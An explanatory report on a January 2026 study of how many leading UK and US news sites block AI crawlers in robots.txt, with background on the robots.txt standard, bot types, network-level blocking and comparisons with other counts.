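# How many top news sites block AI bots, and what the blocking achieves: the January 2026 study and the evidence around it

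## How a news site tells AI bots to stay away

BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* found that 79% of nearly 100 leading news websites in the UK and the US block at least one bot that gathers text for training AI models, and 71% block at least one bot that fetches pages for live AI answers. The trade publication Press Gazette reported the 79% figure on 22 January 2026.

BuzzStream, which sells software for digital public relations, wanted to know whether coverage on these sites could still appear in AI products. It read each site's robots.txt, a plain text file that lists which bots may fetch which pages. Anyone can open the file by adding /robots.txt to the site's address. A bot, or crawler, is a program that fetches web pages automatically. A "block" in robots.txt is a written request, so it does not stop a bot whose operator ignores it.

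### The robots.txt file

Martijn Koster came up with the robots.txt file in 1994 after automated visitors had overwhelmed his website. Search engines and other crawler operators adopted it, and it then worked as an informal standard for more than 20 years, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. It was meant to help site owners manage the load on their servers, and who could reuse a site's text, and for what, was not yet an issue.

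The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the formal version as a proposed standard in 2022. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, defines a robots.txt file as a series of groups. Each group opens with one or more "User-agent" lines, which name the bots it addresses. The "Allow" and "Disallow" lines below them each give a path, the part of a web address after the site's name. Since every path begins with a slash, `Disallow: /` covers the whole site, while `Disallow: /archive/` covers only the archive.

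A bot that follows the standard first looks for a group of rules containing its own name. If several groups name it, the bot merges them. If none does, it uses the wildcard group, which is headed by an asterisk. If the file has no wildcard group, the bot may fetch everything. The bot then compares the page's address with each rule in its group and applies the longest rule that matches. If an Allow and a Disallow rule are equivalent, the bot should follow the Allow rule. It may also fetch any page that matches no rule.

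People often misread the wildcard, which applies only to bots that the file does not name. A bot with its own group ignores it. Suppose a site writes `Disallow: /` under the wildcard and then adds a separate group that keeps one particular bot out of the archive. That bot may now fetch everything except the archive. Some sites use this rule to create an allowlist, refusing all bots under the wildcard and then naming the few they accept. The longest-match rule can also leave a block incomplete. A group with both `Disallow: /` and `Allow: /press/` leaves the press releases open, whichever line comes first.

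The standard's requirements bind only bot operators who choose to follow it. Koster and colleagues state that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". They advise site owners who need to control access to use a proper security measure, such as a login, and warn that listing a path in robots.txt makes that path public.

### The bots a site can name

A robots.txt file addresses each bot by its user-agent name, which the operator chooses and the bot should include in every request. The large AI companies run separately named bots for different purposes. Training bots collect text for training models, search bots build an index from which an AI product picks its sources, and user-triggered fetchers open a page when someone's question calls for it. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, makes the same distinctions in its *Bot reference* table, where it labels the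 three types AI Crawler, AI Search and AI Assistant.

| Operator | Training | Search | User-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Google | Google-Extended (a name in robots.txt only) | Googlebot | Google-Agent, among others |
| Apple | Applebot-Extended | | |
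| Common Crawl | CCBot | | |

Blocking a training bot has a fairly narrow effect. OpenAI takes a rule against GPTBot to mean that it should not use the site's content to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its products. Anthropic describes ClaudeBot similarly but excludes only the site's "future materials", so the rule does not cover text the company already holds. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also honoured a general "no AI training" signal, though a rule that names ClaudeBot overrides it. BuzzStream lists Applebot-Extended as the name a site can block to refuse training of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features.

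CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl, a non-profit that maintains a free archive of the web and does not sell an AI product. Many AI developers have trained models on copies from this archive, so a site's articles can reach a developer even if the site blocks that developer's own bot. A publisher who disallows GPTBot but not CCBot leaves this route open.

Publishers get a clearer benefit from allowing search bots, which can make their sites more visible in AI search. Sites that block OAI-SearchBot do not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, according to OpenAI, although ChatGPT may still show them as navigational links. OpenAI treats the settings for OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot as independent, so a newspaper can block GPTBot, which collects training text, and stay visible in ChatGPT search. If a site allows both bots, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Anthropic says only that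 blocking Claude-SearchBot "may reduce" a site's visibility and accuracy in search results. According to the bot directory Temso, Perplexity's documentation describes PerplexityBot as a tool for surfacing and linking websites, and Perplexity says there that it does not use the bot to collect text for training models.

Robots.txt is least binding on user-triggered fetchers. OpenAI says that because a person initiates the visit, robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. That wording was new when BuzzStream's figures came out. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* dates the change to 9 December 2025, when OpenAI removed language that had placed ChatGPT-User under robots.txt along with its other bots. Google says that its own user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, and Temso's *Perplexity-User* attributes the same position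 to Perplexity. Anthropic, by contrast, says that its bots honour robots.txt, and that a site which disables Claude-User will stop its system from retrieving the site's pages in response to a user's query. These are stated policies, and tests and server logs are needed to establish what the bots do in practice.

Two names that appear in many robots.txt files, anthropic-ai and Claude-Web, look obsolete because neither is among the three robots Anthropic says it uses. BuzzStream marks anthropic-ai as "legacy" but counts Claude-Web as a live retrieval bot, and its list of 11 names leaves out both Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot. A bot searches the file for its own name, so a rule against Claude-Web does not stop Claude-User. A publisher who wrote that rule some years ago and has not checked it since may wrongly believe that the site is refusing Claude's live visits.

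BuzzStream's 71% figure is based on its "retrieval" category, which mixes two kinds of bot. OAI-SearchBot builds an index, while ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User fetch single pages on request. BuzzStream puts PerplexityBot in a category of its own, "indexing", although Cloudflare classes it as the same kind of bot as OAI-SearchBot.

### Google-Extended and Googlebot

Google's existing crawlers fetch a site's pages, and Google then checks the site's rule for Google-Extended to decide what it may do with the copies. No separate bot visits under that name. According to Google, the rule covers two uses. One is training future Gemini models, which power the Gemini app and the Gemini service on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. The other is grounding in those products, which means giving a model pages from Google's search index when someone asks a question, so that its answer is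 more accurate and relevant. BuzzStream classifies Google-Extended as training, but a site that disallows it also refuses a form of live retrieval.

The rule does not affect whether a site appears in Google Search, and Google does not use it as a ranking signal. It also does not keep a site out of AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results, or AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. Both draw on the Search index, which Googlebot supplies. Google's *AI features and your website* describes AI as integral to Search and names the rules for Googlebot as the way to control how sites are crawled for Search. A publisher who wants to leave AI Overviews through robots.txt must therefore disallow Googlebot, which also stops crawling for ordinary Google results.

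Other tools existed, but they restricted more than AI use. A "nosnippet" instruction on a page, for instance, tells Google not to show extracts from it. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains that this keeps the page's content out of AI Overviews but also removes the preview text from its ordinary search listing. In January 2026, the month of the BuzzStream figures, Google was still only exploring a separate opt-out.

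That has since changed, though not in robots.txt. On 3 June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced the test of a switch in Search Console, the dashboard where owners manage how their sites appear in Search. The UK's competition regulator imposed new requirements on Google the same day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported that the switch had reached all websites worldwide by 31 August. The switch lets owners remove their site's links and content from AI Overviews and AI Mode while keeping the site in ordinary results. It does not affect training, and Google's *Search generative AI control* still directs owners to Google-Extended for that. Because the switch does not appear in a site's robots.txt, a study that reads only those files will miss every publisher who has used it.

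### A worked example

Consider a newspaper that wants to appear in ChatGPT search but does not want to supply training text to OpenAI or Common Crawl. Its robots.txt might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
```

GPTBot and CCBot may not fetch an article at /news/budget.html, because the first group names both and its only rule covers every page on the site. OAI-SearchBot has its own group and may fetch the article. Because that group applies instead of the wildcard group, OAI-SearchBot may also fetch the account pages, which the newspaper probably did not intend.

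The file has no group for ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot or PerplexityBot, so they fall under the wildcard group, which closes only the account pages, and may fetch the article. The wildcard group also covers ChatGPT-User, which might have fetched the article even if the file had disallowed it, given OpenAI's position on visits that a user initiates. Googlebot may crawl the article too, so the article can appear in Google Search and, unless the owner has used the switch in Search Console, in AI Overviews. The file has no group for Google-Extended, so nothing in it stops Google from using the article to train or ground Gemini.

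BuzzStream would count this newspaper among the 79% of sites that block at least one training bot, but not among the 71% that block at least one retrieval bot. The newspaper blocks only two of the six training names on BuzzStream's list, and Anthropic, Apple and Google are still free to use its articles. It would also count as a blocker in a study that checked only for GPTBot, but not in one that checked only for ClaudeBot or required a site to block every training bot.

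If the last line were changed to `Disallow: /`, the file would tell ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and Googlebot to stay away from the whole site, unless the newspaper gave Googlebot a group of its own. OAI-SearchBot would still have full access. A researcher who searched this file for the word "ClaudeBot" would find nothing and might record no block, although applying the standard's rules would show a complete one.

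### Blocking at the network level

A site can also refuse to serve pages to bots instead of just asking them to stay away. Its own server, or a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that answers visitors on the site's behalf, checks each request and rejects those it judges to be from an unwanted bot. It can identify a bot by the name the bot gives, the internet address the request comes from, or a "fingerprint" of technical details characteristic of the program. Cloudflare and Akamai sell such services. In its advice to advertisers whose pages its bots cannot reach, OpenAI treats robots.txt and these services as separate layers, both of which must allow a bot through.

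Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who directs search strategy at the Telegraph, told BuzzStream that blocking through robots.txt is "almost wholly ineffective" and that publishers need to block bots at the content delivery network (CDN). Even there, he said, blacklisting certain bots is often not enough, because operators can rotate their internet addresses, give a false name or get pages through third parties. The defences are sometimes very expensive. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he gave no measurements, but his account of how robots.txt works agrees with the standard, which does not present it as a security measure.

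Anthropic warns that blocking its bots' internet addresses may not guarantee a lasting opt-out, because a bot that cannot reach the site cannot read its robots.txt. Under the robots.txt standard that Koster and colleagues set out, a crawler that requests the file and receives an error code between 400 and 499, such as "403 Forbidden", may treat the file as unavailable and fetch anything on the server. A site that uses both robots.txt and network-level blocking therefore needs to leave robots.txt readable.

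A network filter cannot block Google-Extended, because no request arrives under that name. Blocking Googlebot instead would also cut off ordinary search. A publisher who wants to opt out of Gemini but stay in Google Search therefore has to rely on the written rule in robots.txt.

A network-level block also doesn't appear in robots.txt. A newspaper could block every AI bot at its CDN without naming any in the file, and a count based on robots.txt would record it as blocking none.

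## What the January 2026 study counted and found

BuzzStream's customers make their living by getting press coverage for brands, and many people in that trade now also want those brands to appear in AI answers.

Vince Nero, the company's director of content marketing, set out to see how many news sites block AI bots. He credits the idea to Screaming Frog, a British search marketing firm. *Out of Cite*, by Walton, Waldren and colleagues, used June 2025 data on the news sites that the firm's staff regularly pitch to.

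Nero ended by advising readers not to avoid sites that block AI bots, partly because robots.txt may not keep the bots out. BuzzStream sells pitching tools, so this advice suits its business, although its *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* later tested the advice. The count is less open to commercial bias because anyone can check the same robots.txt files.

### The sites and the files

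Nero used rankings from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates website traffic. He took the 50 news sites with the largest share of traffic in the UK and the 50 with the largest share in the US, merged the lists and removed duplicates. A site's place on a list therefore seems to depend on where its readers are rather than where its publisher is based.

The lists include more than traditional news publishers. The 25 largest sites include Yahoo, MSN and Google News, which mostly carry or link to other publishers' stories, and Mumsnet, a British forum for parents. Substack, the newsletter platform, is in the top 50.

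BuzzStream also counts each web address separately, even when one company owns several. The BBC appears twice, as bbc.co.uk and bbc.com, and so does Yahoo, whose finance pages have their own entry. Reach publishes the Express, the Mirror and the Daily Record, and their entries are identical. Walton and colleagues point out that a handful of parent companies own the regional news sites in their own sample and apply the same policy across their titles. The 79% figure therefore reflects fewer separate decisions than sites.

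BuzzStream does not give that number. Press Gazette puts it at "almost 100", and the separate UK and US percentages help narrow it down. On a list of 50 sites, every share would be an even number, because each site is worth two percentage points. Most of BuzzStream's national shares are odd, such as 77%, 71% and 29% for the UK and 81%, 63% and 75% for the US. Assuming ordinary rounding, 48 is the only list length from 40 to 50 that can produce every published share for either country. Two lists of 48 would hold at most 96 different sites.

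The date of the snapshot is also missing. Nero mentions that Screaming Frog's work came out in July 2025, and Press Gazette reported his results on 22 January 2026, so he must have read the files between those dates. The date matters because publishers edit these files. Walton and colleagues recorded the New York Times as allowing Perplexity-User in June 2025, but BuzzStream's table shows the newspaper blocking every retrieval bot listed. More sites have changed their rules since January. In *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, Southern (2026) reported in June that Reuters and Time had moved to allowlists.

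In each file, Nero looked for "disallow" rules against 11 user-agent names. He does not say whether he counted a rule that covers only part of a site as a block, or how he treated a site that blocks AI bots with a wildcard rule without naming them. Either choice could change whether a site was counted as blocking.

Faulty rules are a further source of error, because a publisher can write a rule to block a bot and still fail to block it. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported a warning from Anthony Katsur, who runs IAB Tech Lab, a body that develops technical standards for digital advertising. Katsur said his organisation had looked through a large share of publishers' instructions to AI bots and found many typos and misconfigurations. 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024) gives the example of the Wall Street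 Journal and other News Corp sites, which had a rule against "Perplexity-ai". That name may never have belonged to any bot, and Perplexity's crawler is called PerplexityBot.

### The results for each bot

BuzzStream sorted the 11 names into three groups and published the share of sites that block each.

| User-agent name | Operator | BuzzStream's group | Sites blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Training | 75% |
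| anthropic-ai | Anthropic | Training | 72% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 69% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Indexing | 67% |
| Claude-Web | Anthropic | Retrieval | 66% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 62% |
| Applebot-Extended | Apple | Training | 61% |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Retrieval | 49% |
| Google-Extended | Google | Training | 46% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Retrieval | 40% |
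| Perplexity-User | Perplexity | Retrieval | 17% |

BuzzStream found that 14% of the sites block all 11 names on its list and 18% block none of them, but the list is short. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, follows more than 2,000 related to AI, and that most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of them.

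The 50 largest sites block CCBot and ChatGPT-User more often than the list as a whole. Of those 50, 41 (82%) block CCBot, compared with 75% of the whole list, and 52% block ChatGPT-User, compared with 40%. The top-50 figures are calculated by subtraction from Tobitt's counts of the sites that allow each bot. The very largest sites seem to block PerplexityBot less often. BuzzStream's table shows 11 of the 25 largest (44%) blocking it, compared with 67% of the whole list.

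The name in second place, anthropic-ai, probably has no bot behind it. Anthropic told 404 Media in July 2024 that anthropic-ai and Claude-Web were no longer in use. 404 Media found little public evidence that a bot called anthropic-ai had ever existed, apart from the name's presence on blocklists that site owners copy from one another. The 72% may therefore reflect how widely those lists have been copied more than what publishers think of Anthropic.

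Rules against the two old names may still have some effect, because Anthropic also told 404 Media that it had set ClaudeBot, its current training bot, to obey any rule a site had already written for either name. Before that statement, 404 Media had counted Reuters and the Condé Nast magazines among the sites that blocked only the old names and so appeared to allow ClaudeBot.

### What "at least one" does to the headline

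Among top news sites, 79% block at least one of six AI training bots. CCBot is the most widely blocked, at 75%. GPTBot, probably the best known, is blocked by 62%, and fewer than half of the sites block Google-Extended.

BuzzStream's headline figure would have been much smaller if it had counted only sites that block all six training names. It would have been somewhere between 14%, the share that blocks everything on the list, and 46%, the share that blocks Google-Extended.

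Sites that block at least one training bot usually block most of the six. The blocking rates for the six bots add up to 385%, or 385 blocks for every 100 sites. Only 79 of those 100 sites block any of the six, so each blocks 4.9 of them on average. Most of these publishers evidently went through a list of bots or pasted one in.

Without anthropic-ai, the dubious name in the group, the share of sites that block at least one training bot would still be at least 75%, because 75% block CCBot.

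### How much the retrieval figure depends on Claude-Web

BuzzStream's 71% figure for retrieval bots is less reliable. It is the share of sites that block at least one of four bot names, of which the most widely blocked are Claude-Web, at 66%, and OAI-SearchBot, at 49%.

Claude-Web's place in the retrieval group is doubtful. The *Claude-Web* entry in Dark Visitors, a directory of bots, classes it as an undocumented agent because Anthropic had published nothing about its purpose. TollBit's *State of the Bots* gives its type as "Unknown". "Retrieval" is therefore BuzzStream's own label. Because Anthropic has retired the name and set ClaudeBot to follow the old rules, a rule against Claude-Web now blocks a training bot, if it blocks anything. BuzzStream's list omits the two names that Anthropic now uses for live fetching.

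Without Claude-Web, three retrieval bot names remain: OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User. The share of sites that block at least one of them is between 49%, the share that block OAI-SearchBot, and 71%, the share when Claude-Web is included. The published percentages do not narrow this range further. The true figure is probably nearer 49%, because most sites that block ChatGPT-User or Perplexity-User seem likely to block OAI-SearchBot too.

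BuzzStream could reasonably have added PerplexityBot, which does the same job as OAI-SearchBot. If PerplexityBot replaced Claude-Web in the retrieval group, at least 67% of sites would block one or more bots in the group, and at most 82% would, since 18% block nothing. "About seven in ten" may therefore be roughly right for live-answer bots in general, though partly by luck. It is too high for ChatGPT's search bot, which about half of the sites block.

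The same weakness affects Nero's conclusion that, contrary to his expectation, not many sites block training bots while leaving retrieval open. He reasoned that roughly seven in ten sites block both kinds, and the arithmetic supports this. If 79% block a training name, 71% block a retrieval name and no more than 82% block anything, then at least 68% must block both, and only 8% to 11% block a training name but no retrieval name.

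However, a site that pasted in Claude-Web along with other old bot names counts as blocking retrieval, whatever its owner intended. The figures for OpenAI's bots avoid this problem. 62% of the sites block GPTBot and 49% block OAI-SearchBot, so at least 13% block OpenAI's training bot but allow its search bot. At least 22% block GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. BuzzStream reports that The Guardian, for example, blocks the training group and allows the other two groups. More publishers seem to distinguish between training and live answers than Nero's grouped percentages suggest.

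### The UK and the US

BuzzStream also split its results by country.

| Sites blocking at least one bot in the group | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 77% | 81% |
| Retrieval | 71% | 75% |
| Indexing (PerplexityBot only) | 71% | 63% |
| Google-Extended alone | 29% | 58% |

Most of these gaps amount to only a few sites. Of the 48 sites on each list, 37 in the UK and 39 in the US block training bots. The difference for retrieval bots is also two sites. Tobitt describes American sites as stricter on training bots than British ones. The percentages support this, but one publisher with a couple of titles could erase the difference by editing its robots.txt files. Four more sites block PerplexityBot in the UK than in the US.

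The gap is larger for Google-Extended, which 14 sites in the UK and 28 in the US block. Nero looked for the reason but could not find it. Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* suggests that publishers in the two countries may weigh the growth of Gemini differently or have different business relationships with Google, but says the data cannot confirm either explanation. Common ownership may also contribute, since a group that owns several titles tends to treat them alike, and each site on a list of 48 accounts for about two percentage points. BuzzStream does not break the figure down by owner.

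The labels "UK publishers" and "US publishers" can also be misleading, because the lists rank sites by their audience in each country, and some British titles have large American readerships. BuzzStream does not say which country it assigned a site to when the site appeared on both lists.

### Two reports that do not fit together

BuzzStream shared its analysis with Press Gazette, which had made its own count in 2024, but their accounts of the January figures differ on the sites that block everything.

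BuzzStream says that 14% of all the sites block all 11 bots, and Search Engine Journal repeated that figure. Tobitt says that 34% of the 50 largest do. This amounts to 17 sites, and she names them:

- the BBC's two sites, the New York Times, the Daily Mail, the Telegraph, Sky News, AP News and the New York Post
- Newsweek, NBC News, the Wall Street Journal, Metro, Business Insider, ABC News, BuzzFeed, HuffPost and The Hill

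On a list of fewer than 100 sites, 14% is at most 14 sites, which is inconsistent with a count of 17 in the top 50 alone.

The figures for Perplexity-User conflict in the same way. Tobitt reports that 32 of the 50 largest sites permit it, so 18 do not, but BuzzStream's 17% is at most 17 sites across the whole list. The two discrepancies are connected, because any site that blocks all 11 names must block Perplexity-User. If BuzzStream's figure for that bot is too low, its figure for sites that block all 11 could be too low for the same reason.

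The two reports' figures for sites that block nothing are compatible. Tobitt names seven in the top 50: Fox News, the Independent, GB News, Substack, the Standard, the Drudge Report and Politico. BuzzStream's 18% corresponds to about 17 sites on the whole list, which leaves about ten among the smaller sites. Seven out of 50 is 14%, which is also BuzzStream's figure for sites that block everything, so the two are easy to confuse.

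BuzzStream's table of the 25 largest sites agrees with Tobitt's figures where the two can be compared. It shows eight sites blocking all three groups of bots, the same eight as in the first line of the list above. It also shows People, the celebrity magazine's site, blocking the whole retrieval group but not PerplexityBot. Adding People to Tobitt's 17 gives 18, which matches her count of large sites that block Perplexity-User.

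That does not show where the mistake lies. The other nine sites that Tobitt names rank between 26th and 50th, below the end of BuzzStream's table, and neither article mentions the conflict. The two articles may define a full block differently, or one of them may contain an error. The 14% for total blocks and the 17% for Perplexity-User call for the most caution when quoted. An error in them would not change the two headline numbers, because all 18 sites concerned also block other bots in both the training and the retrieval groups.

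### What robots.txt files leave out

Even a flawless count of these files would record only what site owners have written, not whether the bots comply.

The files also don't show why a site refuses a bot. Deck lists several reasons publishers turn bots away by default: to create friction for companies that scrape their pages, to gain leverage in licensing talks, and to reduce the load on their servers. Any of these can lead to the same two lines of text. Some sites may have added rules without much thought, since software developers told 404 Media that site owners often copy lists of bots without checking whether every name is real. BuzzStream counts Google News among the sites that block training bots, but Google trains AI models itself, so its reasons probably differ from the Telegraph's.

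A count of robots.txt rules misses network-level blocking, such as that used by People Inc. The company began refusing unapproved bots outright at the start of 2026, and the number of bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000, Deck reported. Yet BuzzStream's table lists the company's best-known site, People, among those whose robots.txt files don't block PerplexityBot.

A robots.txt file doesn't show private agreements, so it can also make a site look more closed to an AI company than it is. The Wall Street Journal is one of the 17 sites that Tobitt lists as blocking every bot, including all three of OpenAI's. But its parent company, News Corp, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024 that Deck values at more than $250 million.

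In May 2026 the Journal's publisher, Dow Jones, rewrote the file to refuse all bots by default, with exceptions for more than 60, including search engine crawlers and three OpenAI bots. The new policy keeps out far more bots than the old one. But because it lets OpenAI in, a repeat of BuzzStream's study would probably no longer count the Journal as a site that blocks all 11 names, and would show the change as a loosening.

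## Why other counts of the same files give 32% to 86%

Other counts of robots.txt files put the share of publishers that block AI bots between 32% and 86%. The highest figure comes from FT Strategies, the consulting arm of the Financial Times, which found in July 2026 that 60 of 70 large publishers had a rule restricting at least one AI bot by name. New Old Web found the lowest share, among 5,818 English-language sites. The choice of sites seems to explain most of this range, although the list of bots and the definition of a block also matter.

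### The counts side by side

Counting began soon after OpenAI told site owners in August 2023 how to block its bots. By October the journalist Ben Welsh was tracking 1,147 news publishers, and FlowingData (2023) reported that 532 of them had told OpenAI, Google's AI bot or Common Crawl not to crawl their sites. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism then used archived files to check the most widely used news sites in ten countries at the end of 2023. Maher (2024) checked 106 sites by hand for *Revealed*, an article in Press Gazette.

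Three more counts date from 2026. Wrubel (2026) covered the 51 largest US news sites in *Is AI Blocking Your Best Media Placements?*, written for Spyglasses, which sells analytics of AI traffic. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, included 100 newspaper sites in its *State of Web Access 2026*. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, covered about 500 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

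| Count | Date of files | Sites | Bots checked | What counts as a block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowingData (Welsh's tracker) | October 2023 | 1,147 news publishers | OpenAI, Google AI, Common Crawl | At least one refused | 46% |
| Reuters Institute | End of 2023 | 15 most used news sites in each of ten countries | GPTBot, ChatGPT-User | Either one refused, or all bots | 48% |
| Maher | February 2024 | 106 sites from UK, US and world top-50 lists | Nine names, without CCBot | At least one refused | 58% |
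| BuzzStream | July 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 100 top UK and US sites | Six training names | At least one "disallow" rule | 79% |
| Wrubel | Early 2026 | 51 largest US news sites | Training bots | At least one full or partial block | 78% |
| FT Strategies | 14 July 2026 | 70 large publishers | Documented AI bots of all types | A full or partial rule naming an AI bot | 86% |
| Zyte | 2026 | 100 newspaper sites | AI bots | A restriction by name | 64% |
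| IPTC | 2026 | About 500 publishers | 63 names | At least one refused at the site's root | 49% |

### Which sites are on the list

Zyte's figures show most clearly how much the sample matters, because Zyte applied one method to many kinds of site. It found that 64% of newspapers block AI bots by name, compared with 49% of publishing sites and 43% of mass media sites. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports a share of just under 40% across the world's top sites of every kind.

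The figure falls much further on lists that reach beyond well-known titles. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) used a broad sample of the web and found that just over 14% of sites in its "News & Politics" category block GPTBot. In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) followed 8,082 news and media sites from 2022 to 2025, counting only rules against search bots and user-triggered fetchers, not training bots. About 40% of the sites had such a rule at some point, and the largest and most factually reliable outlets were the most likely to have one. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found a similar divide in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, where 60.0% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI bot, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A list of well-known titles will therefore produce a high figure with almost any method.

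Blocking rates also varied by type of outlet. The Reuters Institute found that 57% of newspaper and magazine sites blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that began online.

Fletcher found that the share of top news sites blocking OpenAI ranged from 79% in the US to 20% in Mexico and Poland. In Germany, 60% of top sites blocked Google's AI bot, compared with 7% in Poland and Spain. Each country's list had 15 sites, except the American one, which had 14 because the archive had no December file for the Washington Post. One site therefore changes a country's figure by about seven points, and the American 79% is 11 of 14 sites. BuzzStream's headline figure is also 79%, but the match is a coincidence, because Fletcher counted only blocks on OpenAI and used a much shorter list of sites.

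### What counts as a block

FT Strategies published three figures for the same 70 files, each using a broader definition of blocking. It found that 57 publishers (81%) fully block at least one AI bot. Adding those that name an AI bot but close only part of the site to it brings the total to 60 (86%). Including rules that AI bots inherit from the wildcard group raises it to 66 (94%). Many inherited rules are weak evidence of a publisher's stance on AI because, as FT Strategies notes, a path closed to every bot may just reflect routine site administration.

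Fletcher counted a site as blocking OpenAI if it had a wildcard rule that closed the whole site. Zyte found such a rule on only 3% of newspaper sites, too few to change a total by much.

How a count treats wildcard rules can still change the result for a particular site. In 2024, Maher found that Google News barred nearly every bot except Googlebot. BuzzStream later found that it blocked training bots but not retrieval bots, and Wrubel recorded no AI restrictions. Google may have edited its robots.txt file between counts, or the researchers may have treated the file's wildcard rule differently.

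Checking for more bots can only raise the share of sites that block "at least one", but the choice of sites seems to affect that share more. The IPTC checks 63 bot names, nearly six times as many as BuzzStream, and still finds that 51% of its publishers block none.

Researchers also have to decide how to count sites that refuse requests for their robots.txt file. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), the most recent of these counts, measured 10,000 popular websites of all kinds on 25 November 2026. It first counted 715 sites that refused its request as blocking every bot, and so reported that 25.2% of sites block GPTBot. Four days later it corrected the figure to 16.8%, because the robots.txt standard does not treat a refused request as a block. The correction also cut the figure for OAI-SearchBot from 16.2% to 6.7%.

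None of these counts shows who decided to block the bots. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) points out that earlier studies do not separate rules that site owners wrote from settings that came with a vendor's software. It cites an estimate that content management systems or search optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files.

### Two counts that agree on the total but not on the sites

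BuzzStream and Wrubel got different results for several individual sites, although their totals of 79% and 78% seem to confirm each other independently. Both took their lists from SimilarWeb's traffic data and checked the files within months of each other.

Tobitt and Wrubel disagree most about Politico. Tobitt's report of the BuzzStream data lists it among seven large sites that allow all 11 bots, while Wrubel lists politico.com as one of the most restrictive sites in the sample. Tobitt lists Business Insider as blocking everything, but Wrubel found that it blocks the training bots of Anthropic, ByteDance and Common Crawl and none of OpenAI's bots. They also differ on the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, which Wrubel found open to OpenAI.

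Publishers may have edited some of these files in the meantime, but the counts differ more on Perplexity. By Tobitt's figures, 18 of the 50 largest sites block Perplexity-User, while Wrubel found only two of 51 sites blocking any Perplexity assistant bot. It is unlikely that nearly all 18 publishers reversed their policy within a few months, so at least one of the studies probably misread some files, or the two applied different rules. The estimate that just under 80% of top sites block at least one training bot looks solid, but a claim about a particular site needs checking against that site's current file.

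### From 58% in 2024 to 79% in 2026

Tobitt compared BuzzStream's 79% with Maher's count of 61 out of 106 sites (58%) and described the difference as an increase. The studies differ in ways that make the 21-point difference hard to interpret.

Maher combined Press Gazette's top-50 rankings for the UK, the US and the world, while BuzzStream had no world list. They also checked for different bots. Maher's nine included those of Cohere, Seekr and the media monitoring company Meltwater, but not Common Crawl's CCBot, the bot that BuzzStream's sites block most. Maher would therefore have counted a site that blocked only CCBot in 2024 as open.

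Adding CCBot and Applebot-Extended accounts for no more than seven of the 21 points. Both lists included anthropic-ai, which 72% of BuzzStream's sites block, so BuzzStream would have found at least 72% even if it had checked only Maher's names. The rest of the difference comes from changes in the files or from the different sample.

The change is much smaller for OpenAI. Maher found 60 sites (56.6%) blocking GPTBot, and BuzzStream found 62%, a difference of about five sites on a list of nearly 100. Reach's titles alone could account for much of that difference, because they allowed every bot in 2024 and the three in BuzzStream's table of the 25 largest sites now block training bots.

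Blocking spread mostly to other companies' bots. In 2024, only 17 of Maher's 106 sites blocked any AI bot besides GPTBot or Google-Extended, and only the New York Times blocked ClaudeBot. BuzzStream later found that 69% of sites blocked ClaudeBot. The share of sites blocking Google-Extended rose from about a quarter to 46%.

Some publishers also now refuse AI training but make an exception for OpenAI. Reuters was the only site in Maher's sample that blocked some AI bots but not GPTBot, OpenAI's training bot. Wrubel's table shows 11 such sites out of 51, including the Guardian, the Washington Post, the Atlantic and the Wall Street Journal. Licensing deals, such as the one that covers the Journal, probably explain some of these exceptions. In the same table, 29 of the 51 sites (57%) block GPTBot, nearly the same share as Maher found two years earlier.

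So the share of top news sites that refuse at least one AI company has probably risen a lot since 2024, but the share that refuse OpenAI has risen little, if at all.

### Whether publishers treat training and search bots alike

BuzzStream concluded that publishers generally block both training and live-retrieval bots, whereas FT Strategies concluded that they block training bots but allow bots that index pages for search.

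FT Strategies sorts publishers' policies into four patterns. "Open" publishers set few or no limits. "Closed" publishers fully block every AI bot on the list. Publishers that "split by function" treat bots differently depending on their purpose, for example blocking training bots but allowing search bots. Those that "split by content" close some sections of the site, such as the archive or premium coverage, and leave others open.

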